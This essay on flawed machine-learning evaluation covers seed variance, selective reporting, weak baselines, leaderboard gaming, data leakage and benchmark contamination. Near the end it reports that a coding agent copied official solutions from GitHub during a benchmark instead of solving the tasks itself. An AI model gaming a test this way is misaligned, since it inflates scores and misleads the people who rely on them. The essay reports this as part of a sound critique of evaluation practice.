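Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested five influential algorithms on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games that allows only two to three hours of play per game. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues did 100 runs per algorithm, then repeatedly drew small groups from the 100 to see what a smaller study might have reported. The published medians were well above or well below what an average study of the same size would find.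 One algorithm, DER, was probably better than another, OTR, although the published scores had ranked OTR higher.

Researchers commonly believed that 20 or 30 runs were enough. Agarwal and colleagues put the number at 50 to 100 for Atari 100k if results are summarized by the median score across games. They got narrower intervals from the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the scores and averages the rest. The number of runs needed also depends on the type of interval. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which one method needed 1,000 runs to tell two algorithms apart and another needed 30. The first method assumes less about the data, which is an advantage when a few runs fail badly and a small sample might miss them.

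### Which sources matter most

Researchers who repeat an experiment often change only the initial weights. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much of the variation this captures. They varied one source at a time on five tasks, including image recognition, text classification and a problem from immunology. They ran training 200 times for each source within training and repeated hyperparameter searches 20 times per search method. The choice of data had the largest effect. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the data. Hyperparameter searches caused about as much variance on average as the initial weights.

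A simple binomial model, using the same arithmetic as for the 30-question test, predicted most of the variation caused by the choice of data. This suggests that the main problem was the limited size of the test sets. The total variation was about as large as the individual improvements published on these tasks. The experiments predate today's large language models, so the ranking of the sources of variation may not hold for them, but the binomial arithmetic applies to any test whose answers are scored right or wrong.

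More runs help less if they all share the same choices. Suppose a team tunes its hyperparameters once and then trains $k$ models with those settings. If one run has variance $V$ and the runs have an average correlation $\rho$ because of what they share, the average has variance

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $\rho V$ instead of zero. Bouthillier and colleagues found that repeating training with only new initial weights was never worth more than about two fully independent repetitions, even on the task where it worked best. Varying everything except the hyperparameters was far better, worth up to 100 on some tasks. A hundred of these runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when each run had its own hyperparameter search.

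Bouthillier and colleagues then simulated how often common ways of comparing methods give the wrong answer. One was to run each method once and declare a winner if the gap was as large as a typical published improvement. This produced a false winner about 10% of the time when there was no difference, and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold reduced false alarms to under 5% but missed about 90% of meaningful improvements, because a threshold suited to noisy single runs is far too high for a precise average. They recommend measuring how often one method beats the other across paired runs, and declaring a winner only if the win rate is clearly above half and could plausibly be 75% or more. This kept false alarms near 5% and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements.

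### Reasoning models and agents

These lessons were several years old when language models that reason step by step became popular, yet many papers about these models relied on very small tests. AIME'24, from a US school mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) scored nine trained models on it with 20 sampling seeds each. The same model's score varied by up to 15 percentage points between seeds.

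Hardware also affected scores. One small model's score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared two evaluation programs. One model scored 26.6% with both, and another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. They used only three seeds for this comparison, so chance could account for much of the 4.5-point difference.

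They then retested published methods under uniform conditions, using ten random seeds for the small tests. Several teams had applied reinforcement learning to the same small DeepSeek model, which on its own scored 28.7% on AIME'24. The developers of OpenRS had reported gains of 10 to 15% on some tests, but its three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24. Only DeepScaleR showed clear improvements across the tests, scoring 37.0% on AIME'24.

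Another of these models, STILL-3, is harder to judge. It scored 34.7%, 6 points above the original, which Hochlehnert and colleagues do not count as a significant improvement. Calculated from their figures, the lead is about 2.6 standard errors if the only noise is between seeds, which would normally count as significant. But all ten seeds used the same 30 questions. On the next year's exam, which had 30 new questions, the lead was 1.7 points, or less than one standard error. Running more seeds can show that a model is better on one exam, but it may still be no better on the next.

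Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions, gave consistent gains. OpenThinker, a model trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME'24, compared with 12.3% for the model it was measured against. Random variation between seeds could not plausibly account for a difference that large.

Agents' scores also vary between identical runs, even though their tests are usually longer. In SWE-Bench Verified, agents try to fix 500 real problems in open-source software. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models on it, each with two scaffolds (the programs that let a model use tools) and at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points based on a single run.

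Setting the temperature to zero did not help. One model's standard deviation on one scaffold rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Another model's average success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, which supports Miller's warning that the setting changes what is being tested. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model produced 93 identical tokens and then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. This led to different first commands, and one run put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded.

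Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures are for repeated runs on the same 500 tasks. For an agent that solves 34% of them, the binomial formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for a single run. If variation between runs accounts for 1.5 points of that, the choice of tasks accounts for about another 1.5 (the squares of the two add up to the square of the total), and rerunning the same tasks won't reduce that part. Agents that solve nearly everything should vary less, because $p(1-p)$ is small when the solve rate $p$ is close to 1.

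### When nobody can afford more runs

The cost of following this advice is a serious objection to it. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. SAI estimates that rerunning a typical ICML oral once costs $8,900, so seven runs would cost over $60,000. Researchers usually cannot afford a second training run for the largest language models. They have several cheaper options, but each provides only part of what full repetition would.

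Researchers can train smaller models many times. Salunkhe and colleagues note that an experiment smaller than the headline one can typically test a paper's central claim. Small runs can help estimate how much results vary between seeds and show when a method's advantage disappears with a different seed. But they cannot establish that an advantage persists in a model a thousand times larger, or that the large model's results vary by the same amount.

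Researchers can also compare models more precisely without training new ones. Scoring a finished model ten times takes far less compute than training it ten times, and a paired test on saved answers takes almost none. Wang compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model). An unpaired analysis could not distinguish them on SWE-Bench Verified. A paired analysis put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. But those checkpoints all came from the same two runs, so a lucky seed would have affected all five. The analysis is therefore strong evidence that one run produced better models than the other, but much weaker evidence that its training method would do better again in new runs.

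Reporting an interval also takes little extra work, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for anyone limited to between three and ten runs. An interval lets readers see when the results are too uncertain to show which of two methods is better, although it does not reduce that uncertainty. But Agarwal and colleagues found that their intervals were too narrow with only three runs. The variation between seeds cannot be estimated from one run, and an interval based only on the test questions leaves it out.

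A laboratory that compares two methods but can train only one large model with each can still make a well-supported claim about those two models. That comparison is relevant to a customer choosing between them, because the customer will use the finished model and not train another. But researchers who want to adopt the better-performing method will train with a new seed, and they cannot determine from two single runs how much of the reported gain to expect.

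## Selective reporting and unfair comparisons

Published gains tend to be too large because researchers often choose what to report after seeing the results and usually work harder on their own method than on the baseline. Chance alone would not cause this bias, since it is as likely to hide a method's advantage as to exaggerate it.

### The best of several runs

Suppose the new training method in the invented example is no better than the baseline. Both average 80.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds. The team trains the new method with ten seeds and reports the best run, but trains the baseline only once.

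The chance that all $n$ runs score below some value is the chance for one run, raised to the power $n$. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + c_n\sigma, \qquad c_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, d\left[\Phi(z)^n\right],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

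| Number of runs | $c_n$ | Expected gain if $\sigma$ is 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.3 |

The best of ten runs is therefore about 0.8 points above the average run, which accounts for the team's whole lead over the baseline. If the team also reported the best of ten baseline runs, the two biases would cancel on average.

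A related shortcut is to choose hyperparameters by their score on the test set. Textbooks forbid this, but Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, found it less harmful than its reputation suggests. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each repetition, they tried 30 configurations, picked one by validation score and one by test score, and compared the two on the test set. On CIFAR-10, an image benchmark, the two tied in 48% of repetitions, nearly always because they were the same model. On the three tasks in the main results, choosing by test score inflated scores by less, on average, than the standard deviation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of task and model design. The ranking of designs barely changed when all of them were tuned the same way.

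That is reassuring for benchmarks where everyone tunes on the test set, but less so for individual papers. Averaging more runs reduces noise but does not remove bias, and published gains are often no larger than the noise. Fregonara and colleagues also warn that a comparison is unfair if only one of the methods had access to the test set.

### Choosing datasets, metrics and explanations

A team can also run many comparisons and report only the favourable ones. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of a significant win on any one dataset. Over 20 independent datasets, its chance of at least one win is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

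Research on recommender systems, which suggest films, products or articles to users, gives researchers many opportunities to report results selectively. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 conference papers that proposed neural networks for recommendation. The papers used over 20 public datasets between them, and most datasets appeared in only one or two papers. Metrics varied just as much, and few authors justified their choices. Readers would have trouble noticing if someone had picked datasets that made their method look good, though this variation does not prove that anyone did.

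In some cases, the choice of metric determined which method came out ahead. CVAE, a neural method, was evaluated on how many relevant items its recommendation lists included. Simple methods beat it in every test with lists of 50 items. It beat them on two datasets, but only with lists of 100 or more items, which are unusually long to show a user. The code for another method, MCRec, selected the best test score for each metric separately from different points in training, so its reported results may combine scores that no single version of the model achieved.

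Researchers can also choose a hypothesis after seeing the results. If the team in the invented example noticed that its eight extra correct answers were mostly to arithmetic questions, it might write a paper about a training method designed to improve arithmetic. Readers would think the benchmark had tested that idea, when the same 1,000 items had suggested it. Psychologists call this HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known. The idea may still be right, but the team would need to test it on new questions, ideally after publicly recording the hypothesis (preregistration).

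Even if every team reports its own work honestly, the literature can mislead, because failures mostly go unpublished. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new ideas are real improvements, and that each team compares its idea with a baseline using a single run of each. Bouthillier and colleagues found that such comparisons detect 25% of meaningful improvements and produce a false win for 10% of ideas that are no better than the baseline. At those rates, the teams would get 25 true wins and 90 false ones. If they published only the wins, 78% of the published improvements would be false. If half of the ideas were real improvements, the figure would be 29%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, partly because the failures needed to find out are mostly unpublished.

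### Unequal tuning

Researchers developing a new method may spend months finding settings that suit it, but use default settings for the baseline or copy its score from an earlier paper. The difference in scores then reflects both the method and the extra tuning.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a correction, which is to report the best score a researcher should expect from each method after a given number of tuning trials. It needs no extra training, since the team already has the validation scores from its hyperparameter search. If $\hat P(V \le v)$ is the share of trials that scored $v$ or less, the expected best of $n$ trials is

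$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left(\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\right).$$

The term in brackets is the chance that the best of $n$ trials scores exactly $v$. Suppose three trials of a method score 78, 80 and 82. The expected best score is 80 for one trial and 80.9 for two. A team that reports 82 for this method and 80 for a baseline it tried once might be comparing two equally good methods.

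Which method performs best can depend on how much computing is used to tune each one. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random configurations each of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and a small neural network to judge the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy when up to ten configurations were tried, and the neural network had the higher expected accuracy beyond that. In another experiment, they compared three ways of representing words for a classifier. One was best with under two hours of computing, another with between about six hours and a day, and the third with ten days.

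The correction's formula assumes that the trials are independent random draws, so it does not cover settings that a researcher found by hand. A researcher who already knows roughly which settings work well can also restrict the search to them, which gives the method a hidden advantage. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) criticizes *Show Your Work*. One weakness is that the formula can count the same trial twice, which lowers the estimate. In the example above, the best of two different trials averages 81.3, but the formula gives 80.9. This error matters most when there are few trials.

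### Re-evaluations from 2017 to 2020

Several groups re-examined whole lines of research and compared the old methods fairly with newer ones. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared the LSTM, a network design from 1997, with two newer designs that had better published results. They tuned all three with the same automatic tuner, which ran thousands of evaluations, and matched the models by number of parameters. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

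On a standard collection of news text, the best LSTM with 24 million parameters scored 58.3 (lower is better), while the newer designs, NAS and the recurrent highway network, scored 59.7 and 62.2. Retraining with new seeds suggested that a difference of 1.0 was too large to be explained by chance. Tuning had improved the highway network's published score by only about 3 points, but the tuned LSTM was about 11 points better than an earlier LSTM of similar size, which had scored 69.0. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network's developers had already tuned it more thoroughly. On a third dataset, the three designs scored almost the same.

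Image generation had a similar problem. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces images while a second is trained to tell them from real ones. By 2017 there were many variants. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared leading variants on a large scale and found that most could reach similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts. It found no evidence that any consistently beat the non-saturating GAN, an early version.

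Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could reproduce only 7 of 18 neural recommendation methods with reasonable effort. They ran these seven with the settings that the original papers reported as best, and compared them with simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, that they tuned with 35 trials each. The simple methods often beat six of the seven. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put a relevant item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for one of the neural methods. The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%, but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

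One of the six, SpectralCF, had a main score 50% higher than the best simple method's on the training and test data that its developers had released. But the test data contained far more of the popular items than a random split would. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random splits, following the paper's description, SpectralCF did worse than all the personalised methods and roughly as well as the popularity list. They asked the developers about the released split and got no explanation. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

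Metric learning trains a model to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search. Papers in this field often reported scores more than double those of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested 14 methods on three datasets. They used the same network for all of them, tuned each method for 50 rounds without access to the test set, and averaged the results of ten final runs.

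The results were nearly flat when plotted by year. On bird photographs, the 2006 method had the highest precision, 68.1%, when four copies of each model were combined. There was some progress on cars, where a 2018 method reached 85.5% compared with 81.8% for the 2006 one, but this is far from a doubling. Part of the explanation is that a 2016 paper had implemented the older methods badly, and most later papers repeated its low scores instead of running the methods themselves. Other papers used a stronger underlying network for their own method than for its rivals.

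This copying continues. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks of linked items. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a significantly worse score than an earlier paper had reported for it. In 38.5% of such cases, using the better score would have closed at least half of the method's gap to the best known result.

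These percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some of the scores may come from incompatible test procedures. The highest score in the literature is also the best of many, so it is often partly due to luck, and a careful team that reruns the method may get a lower score. Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons. The rates were lower on a group of datasets that already had a public leaderboard, which suggests that some authors use a weak score because they do not know of a better one.

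### Weak baselines in language-model research

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The standard one for language models is AdamW, and many papers have claimed that an alternative trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change helped. They then extrapolated from those settings to choose the ones for the largest model.

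Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, which matches the speedup claimed for some rival optimizers. Giving every optimizer the same settings does not make the comparison fair, because even similar optimizers can need very different values. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for the largest model.

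Wen and colleagues measured speed by how much text a model needed to reach a given level of performance. The best alternative optimizers also need more computation per step, up to about 10% more in a good implementation, so the time saved at the largest model size could be close to zero. A small gain may still be worthwhile on a training run that costs millions of dollars. At least one large model, Kimi K2, used a variant of one of these optimizers.

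The same effect appears when people speed up software for AI chips. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) describes one program that ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version but only 2.03 times as fast as a reasonable baseline.

In reinforcement learning for language models, the baseline is often the model before the extra training, and its ability is hard to measure accurately. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers that claimed to improve reasoning this way. Most of the papers gave the original model a score well below the one its developers or independent testers had published. In quite a few cases, the model after training scored lower than the original did when measured correctly.

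A model can lose marks because the scoring program does not recognise the format of its answer, or because the tester cuts it off too soon. Training may then raise the score by teaching the model to fit the test's format and length limit. One of the seven papers reported a gain of 21.4 points on a maths test from training that rewarded answers at random. Chandak and colleagues argue that anyone claiming to have improved a model's reasoning should first beat the score that better prompts and settings can achieve without training. They concede that some of their own comparisons are not entirely fair, because the published scores for the original model came from prompts with worked examples.

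Sometimes the fault is in software that many teams share. The usual way to train a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Several papers claimed that mixing the two worked better. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the claimed advantage to two bugs. To save memory, training software splits each batch of examples into smaller pieces and adds up what the model should learn from each. One bug, which entered the popular library DeepSpeed in September 2024, discarded every piece except the first under certain settings. The other gave examples the wrong weights.

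Fixing both bugs raised the score after supervised fine-tuning from 48.3 to 54.0. The mixed methods used other software, so the DeepSpeed bug had weakened only the method they were compared with. After the fixes, the usual two-stage method scored 57.0 on maths tests, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed method. On a Llama model the scores were 43.7 and 21.5. One mixed method was still ahead on tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9. Several papers had used the same faulty baseline, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

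### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Companies can also choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into a rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased variants there and published a score only for the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

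To show how repeated entries can affect scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The researchers also simulated the benefit of picking the best of many variants, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

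LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They say that any company may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that their policy has been public since March 2024. They point out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. They also object that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread. In their own simulation, testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes added only about 11 points, and votes after release would shrink that towards zero.

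Each copy's rating had a 95% interval of about ±21 points, so its standard error was about 11. With that much uncertainty, the best-of-$n$ formula gives an average gain of roughly 20 points from publishing the highest score among 27 equally good variants. More votes would reduce this gain, which fits the operators' lower figure. A gain of 100 points is therefore not credible if the variants are equally good.

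But companies don't submit identical variants. The operators argue in *Feedback on Figure 7* that if some variants are better, a benchmark's purpose is to find the best one. This is right if the goal is to please Arena voters. But the chosen variant may not be better at anything else, and new votes from the same kind of user can't show whether it is. For example, in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made clearer that its ranked Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

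Willison was also disappointed that the operators' first reply did not address the hidden scores. If a company tests 27 variants and the public sees one, outsiders cannot judge how much selection contributed to the published score. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently. The operators did not agree to that. For companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they planned instead to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

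### Incentives and honest mistakes

Publication usually depends on beating the best earlier score, so researchers have little reason to tune the baseline. Tuning takes time and computing power, and will most likely make the new method look less impressive. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues observe that reviewers in their field often accept a win on one or two datasets and one or two metrics as sufficient.

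These pressures can affect results even when nobody cheats. Melis and colleagues call extra tuning of one's own design "nearly unavoidable during model development", since developing a method largely consists of trying it, changing it and trying again. Researchers also disclose some of the selection. Fregonara and colleagues cite the BERT paper, which stated that the developers of this influential language model had trained several copies for the smaller tasks and kept the one that performed best on the data they used for comparison.

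Researchers also check surprising results more carefully than welcome ones. Developers look for a bug when their new method loses, but may see no reason to look when the baseline does badly. The teams that had published on mixed training reported that Llama could not follow the full instructions in the prompt, and switched to simpler ones. Limozin and colleagues found that it followed the full instructions without difficulty after correct fine-tuning. The earlier teams had probably mistaken a symptom of the bugs for a limitation of the model.

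*Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a near miss of this kind. Its authors were auditing their own comparisons of ORCETRA, a system they had built to select and tune models automatically, with rival systems. In a rerun after a code change, ORCETRA's wins rose from 70 to 91 of 131 datasets. The computer had been busier during the rerun, which hurt the systems that kept to their time limit, and one rival scored worse than before on 88 of the datasets. The authors say that crediting the extra wins to the code change was the error they could most easily have published without noticing.

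Some of these cases may not be innocent. Submitting dozens of private variants is a deliberate choice, even if the rules allow it, and the odd data split behind SpectralCF remains unexplained. But readers can't tell from a published score whether its authors were careless, unlucky or dishonest, and whatever the reason for a weak baseline, the remedy is to tune it and run it again.

People who re-test published methods have their own incentives, because a finding that a field has made little progress attracts attention. Their choices also affect the results. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars, while another large comparison of optimizers from the same year found the reverse. They attribute most of the disagreement to the other team's smaller batches, which suited its hardware, and some to differences in tuning.

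## Data leakage and contaminated tests

Rerunning a study's code repeats any data leakage in it, as with the retracted brain-scan study. New random seeds and a well-tuned baseline may not expose the leak either. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) calls a finding reproducible only if its code and data are available and the analysis is correct.

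### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They list eight types.

| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on the examples it learned from. |
| Preprocessing on all the data | Researchers prepare the data before splitting it. If they copy rare cases to balance the data, for example, copies of one case can land on both sides of the split. |
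| Feature selection on all the data | Researchers choose the model's inputs (features) partly by how well they predict the test answers. |
| Duplicates | The same example is in both the training set and the test set. |
| Illegitimate features | An input stands in for the answer. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included the use of drugs for high blood pressure. |
| Temporal leakage | The model learns from data that is later than the events it has to predict. |
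| Related examples | Training and test examples come from the same people or units. One study of tissue images claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but had the same patients in both sets. |
| Sampling bias | The test set differs from the population in the claim. One autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. |

What counts as leakage can depend on what the study claims. Testing a model on further images from the same patients is fair if the claim is about those patients, but not if it is about new ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also count sampling bias as leakage, which earlier work did not. This broadens the term, because the model need not receive any information about the test answers. They include sampling bias because it also inflates the score through a correlation that does not hold in the population of interest, as with the pneumonia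 models that learned to recognise hospitals.

### High accuracy from pure noise

This mistake is easy to make in feature selection, because the researcher may still split the data before testing the model. Suppose a researcher has 5,000 yes-or-no measurements for each of 50 patients. Each measurement and each diagnosis is a separate coin flip, so no method can predict a new patient's diagnosis correctly more than half the time.

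A typical measurement agrees with the diagnosis for 25 of the 50 patients. The chance that it agrees for 35 or more is only about 0.33%, but with 5,000 measurements, about 16 will do so by luck. The researcher picks 15 of these, then sets aside ten patients as a test set and predicts each diagnosis by a majority vote of the 15 measurements. Each measurement is right for at least 70% of patients, so the chance that the vote is right for any one patient is about

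$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}(0.7)^k(0.3)^{15-k} \approx 0.95.$$

This applies to the ten test patients too, because the researcher used their diagnoses to choose the measurements. Splitting the patients with a different seed would again give about 95% accuracy. If the researcher chose the measurements using only the other 40 patients, accuracy on the ten would drop to about 50%, the same as for new patients.

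### How many papers have leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 papers that documented data leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. They regard this as a lower bound. Fields use different names for the same errors, which makes the errors hard to search for, and most reviewers don't check the studies' code.

The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, has 648 affected studies from 30 fields. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of them. Twenty of the listed reviews give the number of studies they examined, and together they found errors in 560 of 1,014, or 55%. The rate was 15% in one review of neuroimaging and 100% in a review of satellite imaging. These figures are not a reliable estimate for science as a whole, because people are more likely to review a field if they already suspect a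 problem.

Publication in a leading journal is not much protection against leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had over 600 citations before anyone discovered the leakage.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined civil war prediction in detail. Political scientists had long used logistic regression to explain why civil wars break out. Some then began predicting the wars with more complex models, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Several papers reported near-perfect predictions.

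A systematic search produced 124 papers. Twelve of them predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and came with complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan looked for errors in the text and code of these 12 and reran the analyses with any errors corrected.

They found errors in four papers, the same four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. All four appeared in top-ten journals in political science and international relations. Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so information could pass between the two. Colaresi and Mahmood incorrectly reused a dataset with values already filled in, and Wang made the same mistake. Kaufman and colleagues used inputs that were proxies for the outcome they were predicting. According to Princeton University's page, nobody could have caught any of these errors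 by reading the papers alone.

After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's paper, their lead in AUC (another name for the c-statistic) fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The logistic regression models were not even strong baselines, because political scientists had designed them to explain past wars and had not tuned them for prediction.

The leaks affected both kinds of model, but complex models benefited more because they can fit spurious patterns more easily. Correcting the errors therefore changed how the two kinds compared, rather than just lowering every score.

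The reanalysis found no good evidence in these papers that complex models predict civil wars better, though it does not rule out that they can. The available data may be too sparse to settle the question. Nine of the 12 papers gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty for their comparisons. Another paper, by Blair and Sambanis, reported an AUC of 0.85, but its test data had only 11 outbreaks of war, and the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

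### Test questions in a language model's training data

Developers of language models can let test questions into the training data without noticing, because they train on vast amounts of text from the web, where benchmarks are often public. This leakage is usually called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes. The text may include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Developers may also fine-tune a model on similar questions and answers, or deliberately add test questions to raise its score. Searching for exact copies misses paraphrases, which can reveal the same solution.

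Outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data, but they can test what a model has memorised. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular maths benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. It also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. On a newly released test, it completed none of the problems.

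This may help explain the finding, mentioned earlier, that rewarding a model at random could improve its maths. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 but not reliably on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards led to steady improvement. They conclude that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. But long arithmetic expressions differ from MATH-500 problems in many ways besides being new, so the experiment does not isolate memory as the cause. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also attribute much of the apparent gain to the model adapting to the prompt format, which fits Chandak and colleagues' explanation.

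Training on test questions raises scores, though perhaps by less than one might expect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment with a Qwen model. Fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples gave an average score of 42.5% on six benchmarks. Fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks gave 53.3%, but fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2%. *Gaperon* (2025) also describes training language models directly on test data. The benefit was smaller than expected and shrank as more test data was added.

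### Flawed and memorised coding tests

Contamination is a particular problem for coding benchmarks that use real bugs from public software, because the fixes are public too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model tested could recall the fix or the exact problem text for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and the code that fixed it.

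OpenAI also had engineers check 138 of the 500 tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, so at least 16% of all 500 tasks are flawed. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark.

Memorisation helps a model more when the tests are flawed. In some tasks, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. A good programmer would fail such a task, but a model that remembered the original fix could pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one task, the model mentioned a parameter that the task did not specify but that a later version of the software introduced.

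OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July, it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's 731 tasks were broken too. The best score had by then reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, so the flaws could raise scores as well as lower them.

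Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. Several of the researchers work at Scale AI, which developed the benchmark. Their total of 480 is much higher than OpenAI's estimate partly because it includes every task whose own files were changed, including 15 whose new wording fixed no defect. They checked an edited description by having an engineer who had not seen the original solution write a fix from the new text alone.

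Dan and colleagues also found that agents could look up answers during the test. One leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those. The revised test lets agents connect only to the model itself, and the best system solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. They acknowledge that blocking the internet cannot remove what a model memorised in training, and the official solutions are all older than the models.

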